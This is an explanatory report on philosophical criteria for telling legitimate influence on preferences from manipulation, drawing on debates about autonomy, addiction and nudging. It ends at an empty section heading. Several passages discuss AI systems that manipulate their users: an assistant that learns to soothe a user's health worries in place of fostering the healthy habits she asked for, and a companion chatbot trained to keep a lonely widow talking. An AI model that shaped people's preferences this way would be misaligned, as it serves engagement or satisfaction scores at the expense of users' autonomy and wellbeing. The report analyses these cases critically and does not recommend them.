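# Criteria for legitimate and illegitimate influence on preferences, from the debates on autonomy and addiction

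## The question and its standard cases

Criteria for legitimate influence on preferences distinguish acceptable ways of changing what a person wants from unacceptable ones. Parents, friends, advertisers, governments and AI systems all change what people want. Few people object when a friend passes on a taste for a composer, but almost everyone objects when a cult uses drugs and pressure to instil devotion. Philosophers have found the difference hard to state. They have mostly approached it through autonomy, with brainwashing and addiction as their standard examples.

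People who build and oversee AI systems now face this question too. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, calls for organisations to define their own criteria for separating legitimate influence on behaviour from unacceptable manipulation, and to monitor interactions with their systems against those criteria. Researchers still disagree about how to distinguish the two, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

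In this report, influence is anything one party does that changes what another believes, wants or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a narrower term, persuasion, which covers only influence directed at changing someone's belief or behaviour. Influence also includes the effect of a video feed that changes people's tastes without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y. This report also uses the word for desires and longer-term values, except where the difference matters.

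Autonomy means governing oneself rather than being at the mercy of forces that are not, in the relevant sense, one's own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes this personal autonomy from Kant's moral autonomy, which is the capacity to give oneself the moral law. A person can govern their own life and still behave badly. Addiction is, roughly, a persistent pull towards a drug or activity that a person finds hard to resist even when giving in does harm.

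### Why an outside cause is not the fault

The simplest criterion would reject any want that came from outside the person. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith came close to it in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that wants are urgent only if they are "original with" the individual, and that nobody can defend production as satisfying wants that production created. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961, as the economist David Henderson recounts in Econlib's biography of Galbraith. Hayek agreed that most wants are learned. He wrote that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn the rest from what they see around them, including their enjoyment of music and literature. A criterion that dismissed all learned wants would therefore dismiss the desire for culture too.

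Hayek's reply leaves Galbraith a narrower complaint, about producers who create the wants they profit from satisfying. That may be a reason for suspicion, but a piano teacher also creates a desire for the lessons she sells.

Research on how preferences change supports Hayek's premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences cites models that trace changes to social imitation, parents, habit and patterns of production. In *Premise one* (2023), an essay on human values and AI, Nora Ammann argues that people need such changes. Humans start life with an incomplete picture of the world and keep meeting situations on which they have no view, so they have to acquire new values. An adult's values could all have been latent in the child, Ammann argues, only if the child's picture of the world already contained everything the person would ever care about.

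Some preferences change only because a belief changes. In one of Ammann's examples, a person who likes chocolates values a yellow box until they learn that it is empty. What they care about for its own sake has not changed, and an influencer who truthfully told them about the box has done nothing troubling. The harder cases are those in which a person starts or stops caring about something for its own sake.

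Incompatibilists hold that if events beyond our control fully determine our motives, we do not govern ourselves at all. They may be right about free will, but their view does not help distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, because it applies equally to a taste in composers acquired from a friend and to devotion instilled by a cult.

### Brainwashing and addiction

Since everyone acts under influences they did not choose, a theory of autonomy has to distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes brainwashing and addiction as the favourite examples of the undermining kind. In brainwashing, another party reshapes a person's outlook, perhaps so thoroughly that the person can no longer question it. Addiction requires no other party, because the threat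 comes from the person's own motives, and the person may see it clearly and hate it. In both cases people act, often on purpose and for reasons they can give, yet observers hesitate to say that they govern themselves.

Philosophers agree on these cases but disagree about what is wrong in them. On what the entry calls coherentist accounts, the fault is a conflict between a motive and the person's own point of view. On other accounts, it is a failure to respond to reasons for acting differently. On still others, it is the lack of a capacity to examine and revise one's own motives. If indoctrination has removed that capacity, the indoctrinators in effect govern the person. These accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. An addict who has no objection to the addiction, but could not stop for any reason, is autonomous on coherentist accounts and not autonomous on accounts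 that require a response to reasons.

The disagreement has lasted partly because the person who governs is also the person being governed. When an army dictates laws to a president, an onlooker can tell which of them holds the power. Within one mind, it is unclear what could make a craving "external". One proposal is that unwilling addicts are passive bystanders to their cravings. The entry objects that this makes addicts too much like people with the involuntary movements of Tourette's syndrome. Someone who takes a drug acts intentionally, even deliberately, so the proposal doesn't explain how an intentional act can fail to be self-governed.

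### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate depending on how it came about, leaving aside whether the new values are good. The term comes from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures behind an institution. A fairly elected government, for example, can be legitimate and still govern badly. The process matters because a change of values also changes the standard by which the person would assess the result. The change may look like a loss by the old values and a gain by the new ones, and it is not obvious which set should decide.

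A drawback of this usage is that calling an influence illegitimate does not settle whether anyone should use it. If someone slips a drug into a violent man's coffee and he becomes gentle, the influence is illegitimate even though the result is welcome.

*The Value Change Problem*, the series that includes Ammann's essay, offers three cases with the same result, so the result cannot explain any difference between them.

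Daniel finds jazz dull, and he falls asleep during parts of a concert he attends with a friend who loves it. But he suspects he is missing something in the music, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention. Over time the music begins to sound different, and he comes to love it as his friend does. He could have stopped at any point. The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose work Ammann draws on, calls this kind of effort aspiration, in which a person pursues something because they partly grasp its value.

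Elsa also starts with no feeling for jazz. She joins a cult that reveres it and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make members love the music. She may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings. The cult then exploits her psychological make-up through these methods, and she loses much of her control over what is happening to her.

Finley neither likes nor dislikes jazz. A recommender system, the software that picks which videos to show next, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. Within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, and the company shaped the feed more to serve its commercial interests than to broaden Finley's horizons. Such feeds can also encourage compulsive viewing. But nobody drugged Finley or applied the pressure that Elsa faced.

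Ammann judges Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate, and Finley's neither clearly one nor the other. She explains these verdicts by how far each person directed the change and could correct its course. The verdicts on Daniel and Elsa are hard to dispute, so they do little to help choose between theories. Their stories also differ in almost every way that could matter, including who began the change, what methods brought it about, whether drugs played a part, and whether the person could leave. Comparing them therefore cannot show which of these differences explain the verdicts. Finley's story has some features of each, so theories that agree about Daniel and Elsa can disagree about Finley.

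### What a criterion can judge

A criterion can apply to the person's state after the change, the process that produced it, or the influencer's act. For Elsa, these are her present relation to her love of jazz, the weeks of drugs and pressure, and what the cult's leaders did and why. A fault in one does not imply a fault in the others. A person can drift into addiction without anyone having wronged them, and a swindler can try to manipulate people without changing anyone.

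Sometimes only the act of influencing differs, while the person's response is the same. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that prompts a person to stand up. If it does so because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the prompt may well serve that person. If the purpose is mainly to meet an insurer's compliance requirement, the same prompt may be exploitative. Criteria that judge the act are harder to apply when no one intended the effect. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises this problem for systems whose influence arises in interaction, with no identifiable human intention behind it. Finley's feed may be such a system.

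Five tests recur in the debates on autonomy, addiction and AI.

| Test | What it asks | What it mainly judges |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Does the person, on reflection, approve of being moved by the desire? | State |
| History | Did the desire arise in a way the person accepted, or would accept on learning of it? | Process |
| Reasons | Can the person still recognise reasons to choose otherwise, and act on them? | State |
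| Disclosure | Is the influence open, or would it survive if the person found out about it? | Act |
| Exit | Can the person slow, stop or reverse the change while it is under way? | Process |

Daniel passes all five tests. Elsa's result depends on the test. If the cult is thorough, she will sincerely approve of her love of jazz, so she may pass the endorsement test but badly fail the exit test. Finley approves too, and can close the app at any moment, though compulsive viewing would make that harder. Finley's result on the history test depends on how Finley would react to learning how the system chose the videos, which nobody has asked yet.

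### What a usable criterion needs

A test can sort imagined cases well and still be useless to a regulator, a doctor or an engineer. The standard used here has four parts: something observable, a threshold, a baseline, and a verdict that the influence itself cannot produce. No single author proposes this standard; it is based on difficulties that several authors raise separately.

The criterion has to depend on something that somebody can observe. Asking people whether an influence was hidden from them is unreliable, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). People may be mistaken about how a system works, its designers may not fully understand it either, and asking someone whether a system changed their behaviour can itself prompt a yes. Intent is no easier to establish, since researchers do not agree on what would show that an AI system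 was planning to affect its user.

A criterion also needs a threshold, because most of the relevant properties come in degrees. It must specify how wide a range of reasons a person must be able to respond to, how well they must reason, and which of their attitudes they must be able to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy leaves these questions open, and adds that attempts to state the minimum for self-government tend to state the minimum for acting at all. Much ordinary shopping would fail a very demanding threshold, while Elsa would pass a sufficiently lax one.

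Saying that a system influenced someone requires a baseline, or an answer to the question "relative to what?", as Carroll, Foote and colleagues put it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They compare how the person's preferences changed with how they would have changed had the system done nothing. Comparing them with the person's initial preferences is less useful because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps a reader informed. If Finley's friends were all jazz lovers and would have won Finley over within the year, the feed had less influence than it seems. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the feed, and the researchers acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. A baseline also measures only how much influence there was, which doesn't settle whether it was legitimate, since an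 excellent teacher also leaves pupils very different from how they would otherwise have been.

Finally, the influence must not be able to create the approval used to justify it. The debate on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options, illustrates this most clearly. Listing the healthy dishes first on a menu is one example. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would, on reflection, judge themselves better off for it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) develops an objection by L. A. Paul and Sunstein, using the case of a person who prefers to remain child-free but whom the government nudges into adopting. The new parent bonds with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test only because it changed the values the parent uses to judge it. Carroll,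 Foote and colleagues describe a similar case involving AI, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with a diet that might have horrified her at the start.

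Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that people might be happy with a life-changing choice whichever way they decide. If so, their later approval cannot show which way anyone should have steered them.

Requiring approval beforehand would have blocked the adoption nudge and kept the assistant to Alice's first request. But it would also let a child who sees no point in reading refuse to go to school. And it protects only people whom the influence has not yet reached. If Elsa were asked after her first month in the cult whether she consented to a second, her answer would reflect preferences the cult had already begun to shape.

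## Endorsement of one's own desires

The endorsement test goes back to "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Gary Watson reprinted it beside his own reply in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt wanted to explain how people can act on a desire they really have and still rightly complain that it moved them against their will. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the same decade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both wanted to identify which choices deserve protection from paternalistic interference. A choice that expresses someone's own commitments has a claim to protection that a choice made against those commitments may lack.

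### Frankfurt's three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or finish a piece of work. People have many of these at once and never act on most of them. Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the desire that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire about desires, such as wanting to want something.

Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what craving felt like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, and he might even arrange things so that he can't. Someone who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, however, wants that desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and his account depends on it. He calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton". In his view, non-human animals and very young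 children are wantons, and some adults may be. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical dependence, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. By siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own. He can therefore say without contradiction that a force other than his own drives him to the drug, even though the craving is in his own mind.

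The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to refrain from it. He may plan carefully how to get his next dose, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on, so acting on either one is not a defeat for him. He neither endorses his craving nor rejects it.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that this man's will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. Yet he takes it "freely and of his own free will", because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to have moving him. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, points out that Frankfurt is using two ideas of freedom. The more demanding one requires that a person could have had a different will, while the other requires only that he has the will he wants. In 1971 Frankfurt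 called only the more demanding idea "freedom of the will", but Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's later work drops it in favour of the other. The endorsement test also relies on the less demanding idea. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, explains that the pair of cases is useful because neither addict has control over taking the drug, and they differ only in whether taking it expresses who they are.

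The three men are inventions. Heyman (2017) tests the account on people who meet psychiatric criteria for substance dependence.

### Values, plans and cares

Other philosophers kept the idea that a motive is a person's own when it fits that person's standpoint, but disagreed about what a standpoint is.

For Watson, endorsement consists of value judgements. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both want to do something they see nothing in favour of, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. On Watson's view, people act freely when they are moved by what they judge worth doing. He identifies their values with the principles and ends that they would, in a cool and honest moment, set out as making up a good and defensible life. These judgements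 are primarily about actions. People usually ask what is worth doing, and the answer is why they want the matching desire to move them. Moral-sounding attitudes don't automatically count as value judgements. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still shrink from it after they stop seeing any reason to stay married.

Michael Bratman explains endorsement in terms of plans and policies. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the fact that adults reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as persisting through time. A review of his essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews treats people's policies about their own deliberation as central. For instance, someone might resolve never to count anger as a reason for sending an email. If they send one out of anger one evening, they act against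 a policy meant to cover many evenings.

Frankfurt himself came to focus on what people care about. *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005) gives the example of an idle wish to flick away a crumb, which a person may be quite willing to act on but wouldn't mind losing at all. Caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it and taking steps to refresh the desire if it fades. The clearest case is love, which nobody can start or stop by choosing to. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and this love does not depend on first judging the children valuable.

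A person can care about something without valuing it, or the reverse. In later work Watson treated caring and valuing as separate sources of motivation, according to Metapsychology's review of his essay collection *Agency and Answerability*. Frankfurt objected that Watson made human agency too evaluative, since people need not always measure their desires against a standard.

### Where the ascent stops

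On Frankfurt's original account, a first-order desire is someone's own because of a second-order desire about it. Something must then make the second-order desire that person's own. Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order volitions, having several without caring which prevailed. If ruling this out takes a third-order desire, ruling out the same indifference about third-order desires takes a fourth, and so on without end.

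Frankfurt anticipated the objection that endorsing a desire requires an endless series of higher-order desires. He wrote that a person who commits himself decisively to one desire has also settled the matter at every higher level. For example, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work can properly reply that the question of a third-order desire does not arise. Watson thought this arbitrary because refusing to consider higher levels doesn't explain why the desire at the stopping point has special standing.

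In a later essay, which Rostbøll reconstructs, Frankfurt compared the commitment with checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but a person who has no remaining doubt, and who expects any further accurate check to give the same answer, has a good reason to stop. A commitment is decisive when the person has that kind of confidence in it. The comparison is of limited help because a sum has a right answer whoever checks it, and it is unclear what standard a further check on a desire would use. Rostbøll, citing Bratman, adds that people can make decisions they do not identify with.

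Frankfurt then replaced decisions with satisfaction. People are satisfied with a desire when they have no interest in changing it. They are wholehearted when they are satisfied and their higher-order desires do not conflict. Satisfaction requires no further desire or judgement, so the regress never starts. Rostbøll objects that this is very close to Frankfurt's own description of the wanton, who also has no interest in changing anything. Frankfurt can answer that the satisfied person, unlike the wanton, has a higher-order desire and is satisfied with it. But satisfaction might just happen to someone, and Rostbøll argues that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

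The standard is also easy to meet. Frankfurt allows in the 2005 lectures that people can consent to their motives "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. A man who has given up trying to use his phone less would count as accepting the habit, and a company could obtain that acceptance by wearing him down. The standard may be too strict in another respect. Edwina Barvosa-Carter, a critic cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees ambivalence as a normal part of deciding, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. It would be odd to conclude that these people govern themselves less than a contented fanatic does.

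### Why a higher desire should count for more

Even if the regress could be stopped, accounts based on second-order volitions would still need to explain why those volitions have authority over other desires. Watson argued that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. Marilyn Friedman criticized such accounts for assuming a "true self" at the top of a hierarchy, and proposed integrating desires of all levels instead. Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, extends the criticism to theories like Watson's. She argues that any account that gives one part of the mind authority over the rest must explain how that part exerts it, and that the usual accounts do not.

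Frankfurt replies, in effect, that a desire gets its authority from the person's acceptance of it. Having a desire, he says, gives someone a problem, not yet a reason. Suppose a father feels a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. On Frankfurt's view, because the father rejects this desire, it gives him no reason at all to kill, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. If the desire moved him to act anyway, it would have power over him without authority, like a tyrant. This captures what rejecting a desire is like, but a critic can still ask why the father's rejection of the desire represents him and the desire itself does not.

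Watson has a better answer. People can reject some of their values only on the basis of other values they hold, so they cannot reject all of them at once and still have a point of view. Their values taken together are therefore not just one more desire competing with the rest. But this argument doesn't apply to any single value, and an influencer may need to change only one.

### Acting freely against one's own judgement

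A woman on a diet eats a second slice of cake. She would rather not act on her desire for it as she eats, and she could easily have stopped. Most people would say that she ate it freely, yet her desire fails the endorsement test just as the unwilling addict's craving does. Watson admitted in a footnote that distinguishing valuing from desiring does not separate weakness of will from compulsion. He thought that separating them would require a careful examination of what people mean by the strength of a desire.

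One reply returns to Frankfurt's more demanding idea of freedom, on which the dieter could have had a different will and the addict could not. But this distinguishes them by their abilities rather than by whether they endorse their desires. Frankfurt's later lectures suggest a reply that stays closer to attitudes. He says that people shed responsibility for a desire's continued presence by renouncing it and struggling conscientiously against it. The dieter disapproved of her desire but hardly struggled. But by this test, an addict who has stopped struggling after twenty failed attempts resembles the dieter.

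An influence that fails the test has not necessarily taken away anyone's self-government. For example, cakes in a bakery window lead people to act against their better judgement every day, but those people still govern themselves.

### Endorsement that someone instilled

The last objection matters most for judging influence. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from birth to like the lives it has assigned them. Watson observes that such people might well have second-order volitions and act on them successfully. He concedes that his own account faces the same difficulty, since conditioning can also supply value judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on all the views that define autonomy by this inner agreement, it doesn't matter where the endorsing attitude came from.

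Frankfurt accepts that indifferent causes or even blind chance could bring about the inner harmony that he thinks constitutes free will. In his later account, people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whether or not they produced those characters themselves.

Frankfurt had already considered a willing addict whom another person had deliberately made an addict. In the 1971 essay he says that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, much as two people who flick two switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. He can therefore condemn the person who caused the addiction and still say that the addict takes the drug of his own free will. This position is consistent, but the condemnation has to rest on something other than the addict's attitude, because the addict is delighted. The objection does not refute endorsement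 as an account of whose desire it is, but endorsement alone cannot also be the criterion of legitimate influence, which is why some philosophers add a condition about how the endorsement arose.

### A woman who is glad of her AI companion

Whether a person seems to endorse her own desire can depend heavily on how she is asked, as an invented case shows. Ruth, a retired teacher, moves to a new town after her husband's death and downloads an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend. Eight months later she talks to it for about three hours every evening and becomes restless when the service goes down. She had joined a choir but has stopped going. Twice she has resolved to keep Thursdays free for choir, and both times she has stayed at home. When her daughter asks about the companion, Ruth says she is glad to have it.

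Her remark could mean only that she enjoys the conversations, which she could do whether or not she approves of the desire that keeps her in. Suppose somebody asks her more exact questions and she answers honestly.

| Where the standpoint lies | Question for Ruth | Her answer | Does she endorse the desire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order volitions (early Frankfurt) | Do you want this desire to decide how you spend your evenings? | Yes, most of the time | Mostly yes |
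| Value judgements (Watson) | Would you defend these evenings as part of a good life? | Not really; friends should need something from each other | No |
| Plans and policies (Bratman) | Do the evenings fit your plans? | No; I keep missing Thursdays | No |
| Cares (later Frankfurt) | If you lost the wish to talk to it, would you try to get the wish back? | Yes | Yes |

These answers come from one woman on one day, and the date matters. In the week before she downloaded the app, Ruth would have found the idea of confiding in a machine rather sad. But she had never tried it, and she had formed her opinion of such things while living in a full house. Frankfurt leaves open whether a thing's importance should depend on whether people would care about it if they were "properly acquainted with it", and Ruth was not acquainted with confiding in a machine before the download.

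While Ruth is using the app, her answer may vary with the hour. At eleven at night, in the middle of a conversation, she calls it the best part of her day, but at breakfast she is sorry about the choir. Watson describes desires that colour a person's judgement only while they last, so that the person later regrets their effect. He would presumably trust the breakfast answer. But if Ruth starts missing the companion as soon as she wakes up, she has no answer unaffected by the desire to compare with the others. Two weeks without the app might provide one, though for the first few days she would be answering while missing it badly.

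Suppose the provider closes the service in the spring. A year later Ruth is singing again and says she is relieved that it ended. If the service had continued, she might have said then that it had saved her life. Either answer would be sincere, but it would be shaped by the life she was living when she gave it, as was the gladness of the parent nudged into adopting.

Ruth's answer also depends on who asks and how they word the question. If the companion asks whether she is glad of it, saying no may feel like hurting a friend. If her daughter asks, Ruth may defend herself. The wording "Are you happy with it?" encourages her to say yes, while to answer "Would you rather spend your evenings like this than singing?" she has to compare the two. She might say only that she has got used to it, which would be enough for Frankfurt, who accepts resigned consent, but not for a test that requires approval.

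New information can also change whether Ruth endorses her desire. She guesses that she spends ten hours a week with the companion, but her phone recorded twenty-one. Suppose she then learns that the provider trained the companion to keep conversations going. She may resent the training and still want her evenings as they are, which means she endorses the desire but not the way it arose. Then someone tells her that the choir has been asking after her, and she wavers. A rule requiring the provider to disclose its methods would not have given her that information, because it has nothing to do with how the companion works.

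### Whether anyone can measure reflective endorsement

Frankfurt treats what a person would care about, if properly acquainted with it, as a straightforward question of fact. Ruth's case suggests that the question has no single answer until someone specifies how long she is to reflect, what she is to know, and when. Different specifications give different verdicts about her, and the idea of endorsement provides no basis for choosing between them. She may also have no settled view to discover. Watson concedes that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with articulate conceptions of the good. Frankfurt also thought that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as easily as about any others.

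Asking people whether they endorse a desire can change the attitude being measured. If endorsement is a decision, Ruth may decide only because an interviewer has asked her to, and the survey will record an attitude that it prompted. If endorsement is having no interest in change, a searching interview may give her an interest she didn't have before.

Researchers could still measure how stable her answers are. They could schedule the interviews in advance, hold some after a break from the app, keep the provider out of them, and show her the record of her use. They could also watch whether she sets herself limits and keeps them. If her answers kept changing, the provider could not fairly cite her gladness as justification. Consistent approval would be weaker evidence than it seems, since Elsa's might be just as consistent. Consistent rejection is stronger evidence, though it can also have been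 instilled. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, a belief he may well have learned from someone else.

The endorsement test is therefore most useful as a warning sign. When people keep saying, in different settings, that they wish a product had less of a hold on them, there is good reason to examine how it got that hold. Anyone who writes endorsement into a formal model or a developer's rules still has to decide whose answer to count, and from what point in time.

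### Finley's love of jazz

Finley has two desires, and the test gives different results for them. The love of jazz passes every version of the test. Finley is content with it, plans around concerts, reads about the music and would presumably be sorry to lose interest. Timing is less of a problem than in Ruth's case, because Finley had no earlier objection for the feed to overcome. If Finley learned that the company shaped the feed for profit, Finley might resent the company but still enjoy the music.

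Finley's desire to keep watching is less likely to pass the endorsement test. If Finley is still scrolling at one in the morning but wishes not to give in to the urge, the urge fails the test, though that alone would not distinguish compulsion from an ordinary late night. By this test, Finley's love of jazz is Finley's own. Elsa's love of jazz may pass too, so passing cannot show that the feed's influence was legitimate.

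## The history of a desire

Elsa and Daniel may now love jazz in exactly the same way, but some philosophers hold that Elsa could still lack autonomy with respect to that love because of how she came by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares an object's weight, which depends only on what the object is like now, with the genuineness of a banknote, which requires that the right authority printed it. Even a perfect copy is a forgery. Frankfurt thinks self-government is like weight, while his historicist critics think it is more like being genuine money.

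### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele gave the historicists their best-known case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and came to value her work through her own reflection. Her colleague Beth is equally gifted but prefers a more relaxed life. The dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann does, and secretly brings in brainwashers, who instill Ann's values in Beth overnight. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann is and, on reflection, fully approves of her new devotion.

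Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts cannot distinguish the two women, since Beth's desires fit her higher-order desires and value judgements as well as Ann's fit hers. Most people would still say that Ann governs her working life and that the dean has taken over Beth's. Weimer (2009) argues in *Beyond History* that the brainwashers need not remove any of Beth's abilities, including her ability to question her new values. They can put those values at the centre of her outlook, so that she uses them to judge everything else and rarely judges them, just as Ann does with her own values.

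Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values. In Weimer's summary of Mele's view, a person does not autonomously possess a value if such a bypass produced it and left the person practically unable to shed it. "Practically unable" means that the person's own psychology keeps them from doing what would free them of the value, and that nothing else will free them. Mele allows two exceptions. One covers people who arranged the bypass themselves, such as a smoker who hires a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes. The other covers people who have, or once had, other values that support the new one, provided nobody implanted those in the same way.

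Mele's condition determines only whether Beth's new values are her own. If she could return to her old life with some effort, the condition would no longer count against those values, but the dean would have behaved just as badly.

### Whether the person would have objected

John Christman starts from the person's own view of the process. He proposed three conditions in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes before criticising them:

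1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. This lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality rules out only circular preferences and obvious contradictions among a person's beliefs. Christman does not forbid any process outright, because he thinks that for any process, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way.

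The old, relaxed Beth would have fought the brainwashers, so the conditions give the expected result in her case. They work less well for a case that Christman himself raises in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). He might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety teacher's methods. If he would have resisted the lessons had he thought about them, the first condition seems to imply that his love of playing is not autonomous, which is hard to believe. He also concedes that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", since all sorts of accidents could affect what a person would have done.

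Christman later replaced resistance with alienation. The 2009 version, which Quante reproduces in *Autonomous by default* (2012), requires that a person be able to act on a value and reflect on it critically. It also requires that if they reflected on the value without distortion, in varied conditions and knowing how it arose, they would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of their life. The pianist now passes, and so does someone who merely puts up with a trait. Christman is content to let the second person pass because he thinks wholehearted approval is too much to ask of ordinary people.

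Quante objects that the new version sets too weak a requirement. Christman seems to exclude only alienation so deep that a person can't present a minimally settled self to others, and much ordinary unease is less severe than that. A review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that people who have never examined their lives can count as fully autonomous if they would not be alienated if they did. Others may then end up deciding what those people would have thought.

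The change also weakens the verdict on Beth. Weimer points out that a person's response to this imagined reflection depends on the mind they have now. Beth would judge the brainwashing by Ann's values, so she might be furious with the dean and still want to keep her new devotion. Christman could answer that her life story now includes a night when strangers changed her values, and that she could not accept a story with that in it. Perhaps she couldn't, but many people accept stranger things about their past when they like how their lives turned out. The 1991 version handles this case better because with it we can ask what Beth would have thought before the dean intervened.

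### Preferences that shrink to fit the options

A person can stop wanting what they cannot have through a process they don't notice, without anyone brainwashing them. Jon Elster calls the resulting wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after the fox who could not reach the grapes and decided that they were sour. He contrasts this process with deliberate character planning, in which someone who cannot have children, for example, sets out to care more about other things.

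Elster also offers a way to tell adaptation from learning, by changing a person's options and then changing them back. Suppose a villager who prefers village life moves to a city and comes to prefer city life. If she would prefer village life again after moving back, her preference probably just follows her circumstances. If she would still prefer the city, she has probably learned something by living there. Ruth, who knew nobody in her new town when she downloaded the companion, might come to say that she never much needed company. Her response to a few invitations would help show whether that was true.

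Adaptive preferences are a problem for Christman's approach because poverty or subordination can shape a desire so early and so steadily that the person never has anything to resist. Some philosophers therefore require autonomous people to be free of severe constraint by others, whatever they think of the constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) warns that this could reserve autonomy for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. A nun who freely chose obedience might not count as autonomous. Defenders of Christman's approach reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, that the conditions for sound reflection are already stringent and that victims of serious oppression may well not meet them. That may be right, but it makes autonomy depend much more on how well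 someone can reflect than on where the preference came from.

### Children, converts and Athena

A small child has no settled values for anyone to bypass and cannot yet reflect on how its desires are developing. If that made all later values suspect, nobody would be autonomous. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, discusses the same problem for responsibility, which is related to autonomy. Michael McKenna had argued that young children start with whatever values luck gives them, so how they got those values cannot matter. Mele asks us to imagine Mickey, a kind little boy on the verge of being responsible for what he does. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Blaming him seems unfair. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had contributed modestly to the values that the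 manipulators erased.

This suggests a difference between bringing up a child and overwriting a child's values. Parents press their values on children, but the child tries things, gets hurt, argues and changes, and the parents' influence has to work through those experiences. The difference is one of degree, and a strict enough upbringing could come close to what happened to Mickey.

Religious converts can change as suddenly as Beth. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report that philosophers who think history is irrelevant appeal to converts and new parents, some of whom change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. We do not usually conclude that a new mother has stopped running her own life. Mele and Christman may disagree about a convert such as Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians until a vision on the road to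 Damascus converted him. Saul already wanted above all to serve God, and Mele could say that this older value supports the new faith. Christman's 1991 conditions are harder for Saul to meet, because before his conversion he would surely have resisted the change had he seen it coming.

Mele also imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, any of which she can shed at will. Followers of Donald Davidson would deny that a being with no past could have thoughts at all. Mele takes no side on whether she is possible, but if she is, he sees no reason why she could not possess her values autonomously from her first moment. He concludes that autonomy does not require a good history, only the absence of a certain kind of bad one. A regulator could likewise look for specific faults in how a preference arose, without requiring people to prove that their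 tastes have a respectable origin.

### Professor Plum

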